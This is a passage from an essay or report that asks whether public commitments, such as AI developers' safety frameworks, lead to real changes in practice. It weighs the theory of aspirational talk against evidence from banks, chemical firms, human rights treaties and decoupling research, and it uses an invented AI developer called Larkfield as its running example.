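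Implementation brings budgets and dates, which create the pressure on which the argument depends. Aspirational inflation can weaken that pressure. Suppose one competitor answers Larkfield by pledging two rounds of outside tests, and another pledges continuous testing. Each gets a day of good publicity. After a year of this, the journalist stops comparing the announcements with the reports, and Larkfield can miss its target unnoticed. This is a problem for the fifth premise, because ambitious statements give critics more to work with only until there are too many to follow. Christensen and colleagues ask where that point lies but don't answer.

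Evaluation begins when people ask whether the company did what it set out to do. If outsiders tested only six of the eight models, Larkfield can say nothing, which looks like guilt, or claim that the pledge was always a work in progress. It can explain that new information justified the change, or that the testing firms were fully booked. It can also take full responsibility and promise to do better, which starts the process again. If nobody had noticed a problem, an excuse can backfire by leaving the audience puzzled and suspicious.

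In this last case, the talk counts as working under this scheme if the public accepts Larkfield's explanation, although two models were released untested. Even in implementation, talk succeeds by creating pressure for action, whether or not anyone then acts. The four modalities are a good guide to why statements fail, but a company could succeed in all of them without improving its practice.

### Hypocrisy about the future and the past

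Christensen and colleagues also sort hypocrisy by time. Aspiration and deferment concern a company's future actions, while evasion and re-narration concern its past actions.

The chocolate makers Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all expressed support for ending child slavery, but documentaries and studies showed that cheap West African cocoa still depended on child labor. Christensen and colleagues treat this as a warning that a company can keep aspiring to a goal indefinitely without reaching it.

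In deferment, a company keeps its goal but puts off the action. Nike ran a campaign for equality in sport, and critics replied that it paid its own workers unequally. Nike then gave million-dollar grants to promote equality in communities, and its chief executive promised a review of salaries and bonuses, but the company didn't equalize pay across its workforce at once. Larkfield would do something similar if it funded a university course for future testers while half its models still went untested.

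Evasion means distancing oneself from an embarrassing past. The engineering company FLSmidth ran an asbestos mine in Cyprus from 1936 to 1986 and never told its employees that the work might give them cancer. When researchers documented this, management replied that the company had followed the law at the time.

In re-narration, a company retells its past in a more flattering way. In 2010, critics attacked Nestlé over deforestation in Indonesia linked to its palm oil purchases. Nestlé replied on Facebook that it "shared the deep concern" about the damage and pointed to its recent commitment to use certified sustainable palm oil by 2015. Its critics took this as more hypocrisy. Larkfield could do the same by announcing that it had always believed in outside scrutiny and that its pledge had only ever covered its largest models.

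Christensen and colleagues think that critics can make use of all three tactics. A company that makes excuses for a delay has admitted what it ought to be doing, and one that revises its account of the past evidently knows that people are watching. This is fairly convincing for deferment, since the original standard stays in place and critics can ask for a new date. It is much less convincing for the other two. If Larkfield persuades people that the pledge only ever covered its largest models, critics can no longer point to a gap between the pledge and its practice. Christensen and colleagues themselves suspect that evasion serves a company best when it happens quietly. Critics of AI developers can partly protect themselves by archiving every version of a safety framework, so they can compare the original pledge with later accounts of it.

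### The company that keeps persuading itself

Talking about an ideal can also wear out the people meant to put it into practice. Winkler, Etter and Castelló (2020), in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, accept that a company's attempts to persuade itself of its ideals can attract its members' attention and scrutiny. But if the talk continues while practice lags behind, tensions build and the members disengage. At Larkfield, the chief executive might tell every staff meeting that outside scrutiny sets the company apart. The testing team, which knows the real figure, raises the matter a few times and then stops, and the company loses the people best placed to hold it to its words.

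Winkler and colleagues think a company can avoid this by moving to "agonistic" rhetoric, which makes room for open disagreement. The company would restate its aspiration to fit what responsible practice means to people in their own circumstances. Larkfield's testers might argue that outside tests of its smallest models waste time, but that a powerful model used only by staff badly needs them. The company would then change the pledge accordingly.

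Christensen and colleagues could accept most of this, since they already want companies to be more open about their difficulties and to let others take part. It adds an internal condition to the ones they set for a company's relations with outsiders. But a company backing out of a pledge will also say it is restating its aspiration in the light of experience. A reasonable way to tell the difference is to ask whether the new version requires anything the company wasn't already doing. Larkfield's revised pledge would pass if it brought in outside tests of the internal model, but not if it only removed the small ones.

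The article by Winkler and colleagues is conceptual, so its two circles are hypotheses about what happens in companies. Lauriano and colleagues found charges of hypocrisy among cosmetics employees, which fits the vicious circle, although an employee who is angry about a broken ideal may still care about it.

### Words without power behind them

In *When performativity fails*, Fleming and Banerjee (2016) make a more basic attack on the idea that talk changes organizations. They were mainly answering fellow management scholars who hoped to reform companies by encouraging managers to speak differently, but they extend the criticism to Christensen and colleagues' view of CSR. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler's example of a politician who declares that a new day has arrived. The new day has a chance of arriving only if other people take up the words and try to make it happen.

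The people who control a company's money matter most. Fleming and Banerjee imagine a middle manager who declares that the firm now exists for communal wellbeing and employee ownership instead of profit. Shareholders and directors would probably ignore the declaration and might reconsider the manager's job. Larkfield's pledge has a better chance because it comes from the chief executive, but the board could still set release dates that leave no time for outside tests.

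Fleming and Banerjee also suspect that some companies depend on their words having no effect. A company that says "we are for labour rights" may be using the statement as an alibi for doing nothing about those rights. To support their doubts, they cite a €2.6 million European Union research project on CSR that involved more than 5,000 companies. It found that companies' CSR activities, taken together, had made no measurable positive contribution to the EU's economic, social and environmental goals. They think whistleblowers, regulation and pressure from civil society are more likely to change companies.

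The EU finding counts against any claim that CSR in general has large effects. It provides little evidence about ambitious talk in particular, because the project drew its conclusion about all CSR activities together and didn't compare companies that pledged a lot with companies that pledged little. Christensen and colleagues can also reply that they never claimed a pledge works by itself, and that their theory already includes outside pressure, such as a nonprofit quoting Larkfield's pledge back at it.

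After that reply, the remaining disagreement is about whether the pledge causes the better practice. Suppose Larkfield tests every model after a year of campaigning. The pledge mattered a good deal if the campaign won because Larkfield couldn't explain away its own words, but it added nothing if the campaign would have won anyway. Fleming and Banerjee don't settle which is more common. Their argument does imply that a pledge is more credible when the people who set budgets and release dates have taken it on, so it would help to know whether Larkfield's board approved the testing schedule.

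### A theory without a deadline

The remaining objection is that no outcome could disprove the theory. If Larkfield tests all its models next year, a defender can say the pledge worked, and if it doesn't, the defender can say that change takes time or that critics applied too much or too little pressure. The "optimal pressure" condition is especially hard to test, because it explains nothing if the only sign of the right pressure is that the company improved.

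*Sustainable Oil and Profitable Wind*, a study of how the oil company Shell and the wind turbine maker Vestas present themselves on their websites, has the same problem. It concludes that presenting a weakness as a strength might either send a company's reputation into a downward spiral or, "over time", lead the company to learn. A reader can't tell from this which outcome to expect at Shell.

Christensen and colleagues might reply that they only claim that ambitious talk has the potential to improve practice. One clear case would establish that, and the claim is a fair answer to someone who says that talk never changes anything. But it doesn't help an official decide whether to wait for Larkfield or draft a rule. Christensen and colleagues ask how much hypocrisy people should tolerate and "for how long", but they answer that this will always be a matter for debate and judgment. They also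 call for research that follows companies over long periods.

Larkfield's pledge would be easy enough to test if everyone agreed on the terms at the start. The measure is the share of released models that outsiders tested beforehand, the baseline is four out of eight, and the target is eight out of eight. A year seems a fair deadline, because the company already buys this testing for half its models and only needs to buy more. It could have one extension if it announces the new date and the reason before the first deadline passes. If it misses the final deadline, the pledge has failed, even if the company says it is still making progress. A research problem, such as protecting model weights from the best state-backed hackers, would need a longer period with dated steps along the way.

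Reaching the target still wouldn't show that the pledge was responsible. For that, researchers would need to compare Larkfield with similar developers that made no such pledge. Suppose Larkfield goes from four tested models to seven, while the others go on average from four out of eight to six. Two of Larkfield's three additional models would probably have been tested anyway, so the pledge would account for about one. Even that estimate could be too high, because developers that already plan to do more testing are more likely to pledge it. It could also be too low if the competitors increased their testing because of Larkfield's announcement. Minutes of budget meetings would help, since they would show whether anyone used the pledge to get money for testing.

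Researchers would also have to record the pressure on each company as it happened, for example by counting press stories and questions from investors, so that nobody could decide afterward that it had been too strong or too weak. The theory would be seriously undermined if companies with public pledges and steady criticism improved no faster than the rest, or if they usually closed the gap between words and practice by weakening the pledge. Schoeneborn and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 and found relatively few empirical studies on whether talk about responsibility shapes practice.

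Until such results exist, outsiders have to weigh the chance of improvement against the harm that could occur while they wait. At Larkfield's present rate, each year of waiting adds four more models that no outsider has tested. That may be acceptable if the untested models are small and weak, but if they include the company's most capable model, waiting even a year is hard to justify.

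## What studies of other industries found

Few studies of other industries both measure what organizations did after making ambitious statements and compare them with similar organizations that made none. The case studies that support the theory describe the statements in detail but include little measurement of conduct. Statistical studies measure conduct across hundreds of companies or countries, but it is hard to tell from them whether the statements affected that conduct.

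### Banks that took up their critics' language

In the early 2000s, environmental groups campaigned against ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB for financing projects such as logging and palm oil production. In June 2003, the four banks and six other institutions responded with the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging the social and environmental risks of large projects, such as dams and mines, before lending to them. By September 2011, 70 institutions had adopted it. According to one campaigner, a bank only had to issue a press release to join.

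Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, traced how people talked about the standard. They held 42 interviews with 34 people, including bankers, campaigners and consultants, and coded more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks mostly talked about how many of them had joined and why it made business sense. Campaigners replied that the standard was greenwash. One banker admitted in an interview that banks sometimes relabeled project loans as corporate finance, which the standard didn't cover. From 2007 the banks talked more about subjects their critics had raised, such as implementation and transparency, and promised new procedures and training.

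Christensen and colleagues took the term "moral entrapment" from this study by Haack and colleagues. According to the study, the banks entrapped themselves by repeating their critics' demands in their own voice. The researchers expect this to lead to "creeping commitment", in which a bank gradually acts on more of what it has said.

Some of the pressure came from inside the banks. A bank that adopts the standard needs someone to handle compliance, and that person has a reason to argue for more. Several interviewees compared these specialists to soldiers in a Trojan horse, and one campaigner said frustrated bank employees turned to outside groups for support. One specialist recalled that bankers had dismissed greater transparency as impossible and later decided they could manage it. Banks that had stayed out told the researchers that the Principles "may get out of control". These banks had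 a motive to justify staying out, but the remark suggests they expected joining to have consequences.

The evidence that lending changed is much weaker. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any individual bank changed its practices, and that they can't tell whether the criticism caused the shift in language. One campaigner told them that banks usually came back years later with a watered-down version of what the groups had asked for, "for example, a working group or so".

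Meanwhile the banks' press coverage improved. The share of articles that were neutral or favorable fell from 55% in 2003 to 35% in 2004, then rose to 69% by 2010. The banks deserved the better coverage if they had started to lend more carefully. But they may have only started to talk about it, and so gained legitimacy by making promises, as the theory's opponents would predict. The study has no measure of lending that could show which happened. Its evidence is about the banks' language, so it remains a hypothesis that creeping commitment changed their conduct.

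Later complaints suggest that any commitment grew slowly. When the banks drafted a third version of the Principles, BankTrack, a network of groups that monitors banks, objected that they were still financing tar sands and coal-fired power plants. According to Law Gazette, BankTrack published two more critical reports in 2020, on whether the banks' clients consulted local communities and gave them a way to file grievances. BankTrack is a campaigning organization and would probably find fault with any bank, but 17 years is a long time for a gap between words and practice to count as temporary.

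### Interviews and strategy documents

In 2007, Livesey and Graham similarly argued that Shell's talk about sustainable development helped to change the oil company's practices as well as its image. But Shell is one company, and it took up this language after fierce protests in 1995 over its conduct in Nigeria and its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage buoy at sea. The protests alone could explain a change in practice.

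*Investigating industry expert discourses on aspirational CSR communication* (Koep, 2017) drew on 11 interviews with specialists in corporate social responsibility (CSR) and communication in the food industry. They thought that public aspirations set a higher standard for the company and got colleagues to work toward the same goals. They also preferred action to talk and considered verification crucial for protecting the company's reputation. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The specialists' support for verification is more informative than their praise for aspirations, because verification would make their own jobs harder.

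Penttilä's case study covered the longest period, following strategy processes that took place every two years over two decades. Aspirations entered the strategy documents when managers dealt with outside groups. In later rounds of planning, managers spelled them out, extended them to new areas of the business and evaluated them. This counts against the suspicion that companies forget their aspirations once attention moves elsewhere. However, the study relied mainly on texts, and a company can carry a goal from one plan to the next without reaching it, as the chocolate makers did with child labor.

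### Larger samples of companies

Reppmann, Maibaum and colleagues (2025), in *Talk, but don't talk too much*, tested the idea on 820 US companies over 15 years. They used text analysis to measure how much each company talked about sustainability and compared this with data on what the companies did. Companies that talked more went on to do more, but only up to a point, after which more talk was associated with less action.

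Talk also led first to symbolic changes, which later led to substantive ones. A symbolic change might be a new committee or policy, and a substantive one a cut in pollution. This is some of the best support for the theory, because it is roughly what moral entrapment should look like from outside. A critic who checked too early would find only a committee and might wrongly conclude that nothing else would follow.

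Companies that outsiders monitored closely gained more from moderate talk, and lost more from excessive talk, than other companies did. Christensen and colleagues would expect the larger gains, since their argument depends on outsiders who notice gaps between talk and action. The larger losses fit their worry about aspirational inflation, although that worry was about audiences that stop paying attention, and these companies' audiences were attentive.

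Two problems limit what the curve shows. The measure counts all sustainability talk, including accurate descriptions of existing programs. Forty pages about recycling count as much more talk than one sentence promising to end all emissions by 2030, though the promise is more ambitious. The turning point therefore doesn't show how ambitious a commitment should be. Companies may also write about improvements they have already decided to make, in which case the talk predicts the improvement without causing it.

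*Are corporate climate efforts genuine?* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2022) compared 725 corporate sustainability reports with changes in greenhouse gas emissions over ten years. The results depended on the type of talk. Some commitments were genuine, but many were little more than greenwashing. The link between talk and performance looks weaker here than it does for companies' general sustainability records, possibly because emissions are harder to improve on paper.

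Too much talk may turn a company's own staff against it, as some did at the cosmetics company that Lauriano and colleagues studied. They conclude that even a highly committed company may face charges of hypocrisy. But the study examined how employees judged their employer, and it doesn't establish whether their anger made the company improve. The theory of aspirational talk depends on such anger leading to improvement at least some of the time.

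### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The chemical industry is a harder test because critics could check its commitments against figures. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a program of six codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

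The codes specified how companies should organize their environmental work but not how much pollution they should cut. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its progress, signed by the chief executive. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never expelled one for this. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Of the programs researchers have measured, this one most resembles the safety frameworks of AI developers, who also write their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance.

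*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members. It used the reports of toxic chemical releases that US factories have to file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level.

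Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the launch, members improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates they improved more slowly. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for the acceleration in improvement. In King and Lenox's company-level estimates, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, and by less than 2 among members.

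King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a smoke screen, because every member could point to the same codes and outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Careless companies had more to gain from this confusion. The industries that adopt such codes may also be prone to this problem. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of several US trade associations, observes that they arose in industries that citizens and the government distrusted or considered unsafe. Such industries have a strong reason to make public commitments, whether or not they intend to change.

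A defender of Responsible Care could reply that the program deserves credit for some of the non-members' improvement, which the comparison missed. The program's codes called for members to check the practices of their suppliers and customers, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Such an effect would fit the theory of aspirational talk poorly, though, because the theory predicts that pressure will fall on the company that made the commitment.

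The study has other limits. The slower improvement among members loses statistical significance when King and Lenox allow for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that they found no benefit than that the program did harm. Members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The data also leave out accidents and worker safety, which the codes covered too. But the American program wasn't unusually weak. According to *Voluntary Codes*, it was arguably stronger in some respects than Canada's rigorous one, and in many other countries a company could belong to the chemical association without taking part at all.

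In response to the findings, the industry said it had replaced the program's old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) in the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report said his research with Lenox directly helped the program achieve its promise.

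This partly supports Christensen and colleagues. Critics measured the gap between an industry's words and its conduct, publicized it, and got stricter rules. But this took more than ten years and depended on a law that made companies disclose their emissions. King and Lenox doubt that anyone could do a similar study in most industries. They also can't say how much cleaner the members became under the stricter rules, because their data end in 1996.

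### Governments that sign human rights treaties

Governments break commitments too, and researchers have more data on theirs than on most companies'. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of the six main UN human rights treaties each state had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organizations its citizens belonged to. They graded each state's use of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, mostly from US State Department reports.

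Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected the two counts to have opposite effects. The treaties had no means of enforcement, so a government could gain legitimacy by ratifying them without changing its conduct. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But as more governments ratified, activists could appeal to standards that hardly any government openly rejected. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises".

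The results matched their expectations. For an average autocracy with a typical number of links to international organizations, the estimated chance of widespread repression was 28% if it had ratified no treaties and 42% if it had ratified all six. Among autocracies that had ratified all six, the chance was 46% for a state with no such links and 37% for one with strong links.

In these figures, empty promises were not associated with less repression overall, even when activists could use them. An autocracy with no treaties and no links had a 32% chance of widespread repression, compared with 37% for one with all six treaties and strong links. Links were associated with less repression, but not by enough to offset the additional repression associated with ratification.

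Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also estimated the effects of ratification and of links to activists separately, without testing whether the links helped more in states that had ratified. They expected activists to put pressure on governments whether or not they had ratified. The study is therefore good evidence that outside pressure is associated with better conduct, but weak evidence that a government's own promise makes the pressure more effective, which is the claim that matters for aspirational talk. The treaties may still have helped collectively by making human rights a standard that applied to everyone, much as an ambitious statement by one company might raise expectations of a whole industry.

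The evidence that ratifiers behaved worse is weak. The finding was already statistically insignificant when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, though the finding about links remained significant. One explanation, from Fariss (2017) in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, is that monitors have become stricter over time, so a government that behaved the same in 1999 as in 1976 would tend to get a worse grade. Governments were also ratifying more treaties over those years, which made the treaties look harmful. After correcting for the stricter grading, Fariss found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights.

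That doesn't show that the treaties worked. The Journalist's Resource, summarizing an earlier paper by Fariss, explains that governments that already respect human rights may be more likely to ratify, or the treaty may improve their conduct, or both. Outsiders also can't learn much from a signature alone. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found that states with very bad records ratified treaties at about the same rate as states with good ones.

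### Comparing the conditions

Whether studies find that words matter depends partly on how researchers choose their cases. Hug and Wegmann (2012) note that case studies of human rights tend to find that campaigners have a lot of influence, while statistical studies find mixed results. Research on companies is split in much the same way. Most of the studies that find words matter follow organizations that had already changed, at least in what they said. Haack and colleagues, for example, chose a standard that had spread to 70 institutions.

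Case studies of companies that improved after making an ambitious pledge can show how a pledge helps, but not how often. Suppose 100 companies make such a pledge and ten later improve. A researcher who visits those ten may well find a manager at each one who used the pledge to win an argument. All ten accounts could be true even though the pledge failed at the other 90 companies, which nobody visited.

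King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry, where companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could bring in the federal regulator when a company ignored it. It did so twice by giving the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

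| Case | Outside monitors | Sanctions | Measure of success | Years covered | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator Principles | Campaigners and the press | None in the standard, but campaigns could stop a project | Few public figures on results | 8 | Not measured; the banks' language changed |
| Responsible Care | None required, but emissions data were public | Expulsion, never used | Companies set their own targets | 7 after the launch | Members improved no faster than others |
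| Nuclear power | Federal regulator | Regulator could shut a plant | The institute's assessments of plants | About 15 | Lower risk of accidents, according to Rees |
| Human rights treaties | UN committees and activists | None | Treaty standards, graded from yearly reports | 24 | Disputed for ratification; better where links to activists were stronger |

Lack of time doesn't explain the disappointing result for Responsible Care. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so companies could cut pollution within seven years, though that may be too short to change their values. The human rights data cover 24 years, and researchers still disagree about whether the treaties helped.

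Public data weren't enough at first either. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's reported releases, but King and Lenox had to do a good deal of statistical work to compare companies fairly. They conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge each company. King later added that successful programs face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have third parties check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

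The nuclear industry fits this advice best, but it is only one case and was unusual in other ways. It had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that closed a plant for repairs was less likely to lose customers to a rival. Sanctions may be harder to make effective among AI developers, who compete for customers and have more to lose from a delay.

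## The opposing account: words that buy legitimacy and stand in for action

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why an organization might adopt a program like the chemical industry's Responsible Care without changing its work. They asked why modern organizations have so many departments, policies and procedures. Researchers had often found that people in organizations broke the rules, ignored decisions and kept inspections too vague to control anything. These findings cast doubt on the usual explanation, that managers need formal structures to coordinate complicated work.

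Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt many of these structures because other people expect them to. In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, and the signs protect it whether or not anyone enforces the ban. An economic analysis can serve the same purpose. Investors may trust a plan more if it comes with one, even if nobody has read it, and if the plan fails, the managers can point to the analysis to show that they were careful.

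An organization that meets these expectations gains legitimacy. But following every rule closely would interfere with its work, and strict inspection would only publicize the failures. So the organization keeps its formal structure but decouples it from the work. It states its goals vaguely, leaves the work to professionals and collects little data on results. Meyer and Rowan observe that accrediting bodies and government agencies tend to accept an organization's credentials at face value.

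They expect decoupling mostly where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell how well a school has taught its students. Protection against rare disasters is harder still, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether an AI developer was careful or lucky. The theory should therefore apply well to safety frameworks. Suppose a large customer asks Larkfield, the invented developer, for a framework because all of Larkfield's competitors have one. Larkfield's lawyers write it in two weeks from the competitors' documents, the customer signs the contract, and the engineers go on releasing models as before.

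Nobody at Larkfield has to be cynical for this to happen. Meyer and Rowan think the confidence people show in such structures is usually sincere and can lead staff to work harder behind the scenes. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse than others. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. When local units responded without firm-wide coordination, some intended the gap between policy and practice and others drifted into it. An accidental gap is no safer for the people exposed to the risk than an intended one, but it is easier to close, since telling the leadership may be enough.

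Meyer and Rowan offered hypotheses but did not test them. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied a policy that researchers can check. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many announced programs to buy back their own shares. Over six years, some bought the shares while others left their programs largely symbolic, so the same pressure produced both real action and decoupling.

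Meyer and Rowan also thought that admitting the gap and promising reform was a poor solution for an organization, because it concedes that the present arrangements are not good enough. Christensen and colleagues see that concession as useful to critics. A developer that publicly describes its current protections as inadequate has therefore given up some of the shelter that a ceremonial policy provides, which is a small reason to take the developer more seriously.

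### When talk makes action less likely

In Meyer and Rowan's theory, a policy may be decoupled from practice, meaning that the two have no connection. The Swedish organizational theorist Nils Brunsson makes the stronger claim that talk can reduce the chance of action. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Larkfield will have outsiders test all its models if it never says anything about testing. A decoupled pledge leaves the chance at 40%. If Christensen and colleagues are right, the pledge might raise it to 60%. But the pledge might also be compensating talk, which satisfies the people who would have forced Larkfield to act, and then the chance could fall to 20%.

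Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, starts from the conflicting demands on organizations. People expect a company to make high profits, provide many jobs and pollute very little, and it can rarely do all three. But its talk and decisions can be inconsistent much more easily than its products can, so it can talk to please one group, make decisions to please another, and act to please a third.

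His main example is a Swedish town that had money for only one of the many large investments its voters wanted. Before an election, the leading politicians listed 44 projects with a new school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The budget, a month later, left out the school and included four other projects. The town built only one of those four, a new town hall.

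Brunsson's later work gives the example of a council for gender equality. As Christensen and colleagues summarize it, creating the council reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the issue, so the organization can postpone action or even stop it. Larkfield could do the same by answering calls for outside testing with an expert safety council that meets four times a year. Newspapers would report the appointments, an official drafting questions for the company would move on to other work, and the testing budget would stay the same.

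This can happen without anyone lying or even being inconsistent because, as Brunsson points out, one department can produce the talk and another the action. Larkfield's policy team may fully believe in the framework while its product team, which had no part in writing it, works just as sincerely toward an early release.

Compensation can also make it easier to act against one's stated values. Brunsson notes that a liberal government that came to power in Sweden after 44 years of socialist rule nationalized more of the country's industry than any other government. He suggests that such a government can do this because it is ideologically opposed to nationalization. If he is right, a developer with a reputation for caution might find it easier to release a risky model than a reckless competitor would, since fewer people would think to object. The commentary *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency*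 uses the term "reverse coupling" for actions that compensate for managers' ambitious talk by counteracting it. Larkfield would be doing this if it brought forward its next release to calm investors who disliked its safety pledge.

These examples show talk that conflicts with action, but not that the talk reduced the action. The Swedish town could afford only one project, so the school might have lost to the town hall even if no politician had mentioned it. Brunsson would need evidence that the campaign promise quieted people who could otherwise have got the school built. The same problem affects a more recent Swedish study that closely resembles his example of the equality council. According to Lund University, a researcher interviewed public servants who worked on gender equality in municipalities and regions. Their organizations talked a great deal about its importance and presented their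 progress as excellent, while public servants without decision-making power described isolation and weak commitment from politicians and managers. The interviews are good evidence of a gap between talk and action, but they don't show whether less talk would have led to more action.

Brunsson also describes two orders in which organizations decide and act. Leaders may announce a decision and expect staff to carry it out, or staff may act, or settle on a plan, and then persuade leaders to approve it. He expects organizations to announce first when the action is simple, such as paying out money, or when they don't much care whether it happens. When the action is difficult and they really want it, he expects them to get the agreement of the people doing the work before announcing anything. By this reasoning, a developer serious about securing its model weights would build most of the security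 before writing it into a framework. Christensen and colleagues expect an early announcement to help, whereas Brunsson would see it as a bad sign.

### Following a policy that doesn't work

So far, failure has meant that an organization doesn't do what its policy says, which Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call a gap between policy and practice. They argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and has larger consequences. In that case, the organization carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose.

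Larkfield has a gap between policy and practice when it pledges outside tests of every model but arranges them for only half. It can also have a gap between means and ends. Suppose its framework requires a test of 300 multiple-choice biology questions before each release. Staff run the test on every model, publish every score and hold back any model that scores too high. But the questions cover textbook knowledge, and the danger is that a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work, so Larkfield can fully keep its commitment while making the public hardly any safer. The outside reviews of procedure that Anthropic committed to could miss a problem like this.

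Both kinds of gap can appear in the same field. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, a practice borrowed from business. Ninety-three of the organizations had a plan or were writing their first, and what they called strategic plans varied greatly. Some never used their plans, in some cases because they lacked the skill. Others made planning part of their routine but struggled to connect it to their purpose.

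According to Bromley and Powell, an organization that keeps monitoring activities whose benefits are unclear develops a more complicated internal structure, reforms itself constantly, and often diverts money and staff from its main goals. A safety team could spend most of its year documenting tests and have little time left to invent better ones. Frequent revisions to a framework could therefore come from a developer that is learning or from one stuck in permanent reform.

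This is a problem for the theory of aspirational talk even where moral entrapment works. Critics who quote a pledge back at a company can at best make it do what the pledge says. If Larkfield's critics campaign for the biology test and win, the company's practice will match its talk, but the danger will be about the same. To reduce the danger, they would have to challenge the test itself, which requires technical knowledge and access to the models, while quoting the pledge requires neither.

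### Profit pressure on AI developers

In 2024, critics of AI developers applied this reasoning to safety frameworks and added a motive. A developer needs enormous computing power to stay among the leading developers, they argued, and only large technology companies and investors can pay for it. These backers expect a return, and they could move their money and computers to a competitor if the developer held back a finished model out of caution that went beyond its legal risks. So even a developer whose leaders care most about safety has to maximize profit like any other company, or it can no longer compete.

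The critics took OpenAI as their main example. When its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire him and his staff. Altman was back in charge within days. If a board with the formal power to dismiss him couldn't resist this pressure, the critics saw little hope for a framework that the company's leaders could rewrite at will. They expected developers to discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

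They didn't expect public opinion to prevent this, because Meta had published no framework at the time and neither its reputation nor its AI business seemed to have suffered. They were also wary of turning the frameworks into law. Legislators who start from the companies' documents will tend to consider only the mechanisms in them, and companies have reason to favor mechanisms that suit their technology or that they can evade. Meyer and Rowan had similarly observed that powerful organizations try to have their own goals and procedures adopted as rules for everyone.

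The critics' last argument resembles Brunsson's account of the equality council. They argued that public discussion of frameworks gives policymakers the impression that companies are already dealing with the risks, which weakens the will to regulate. They concluded that people who want safe AI should give frameworks much less attention and put their effort into legislation.

The Future of Life Institute has since made part of this case in its 2026 grades. But it also asks companies for stronger frameworks, which would make little sense if it thought profit pressure would defeat any framework. Meta's example has also changed, because the company published a framework in 2025, after signing the Seoul commitments. That counts against the claim that outsiders can't get anything from a reluctant company. However, publishing a document is the easiest part, and Meyer and Rowan would have expected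 Meta to do it once its competitors had.

The critics' argument is strongest for commitments that cost a company money and bring it nothing in return. They accept that customers often prefer safe and reliable products, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may improve what a developer sells. They made an exception for technical safety research for this reason. Keeping a finished model off the market while a competitor sells a similar one is much harder to explain as good business.

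But the critics never said how inconvenient a commitment has to be before a company will discard it. A defender can call OpenAI's delay of Astra a real sacrifice, and a critic can reply that a few weeks' delay did the company very little harm. To make their prediction testable, the critics would have to specify a level of inconvenience in advance, such as a three-month delay while a competitor's model is on sale.

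The profit argument also differs from Meyer and Rowan's theory in what it implies about a framework's text. A company can ignore a purely ceremonial framework, so it has no need to rewrite it. A company that publicly weakens a commitment despite criticism presumably expected consequences if it kept the commitment on paper and broke it. Its staff might have protested, or a court might have held it to the text. So a weakened framework is evidence that the company put profit first, but also that the old wording constrained it somewhat.

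### Whether there is time to wait

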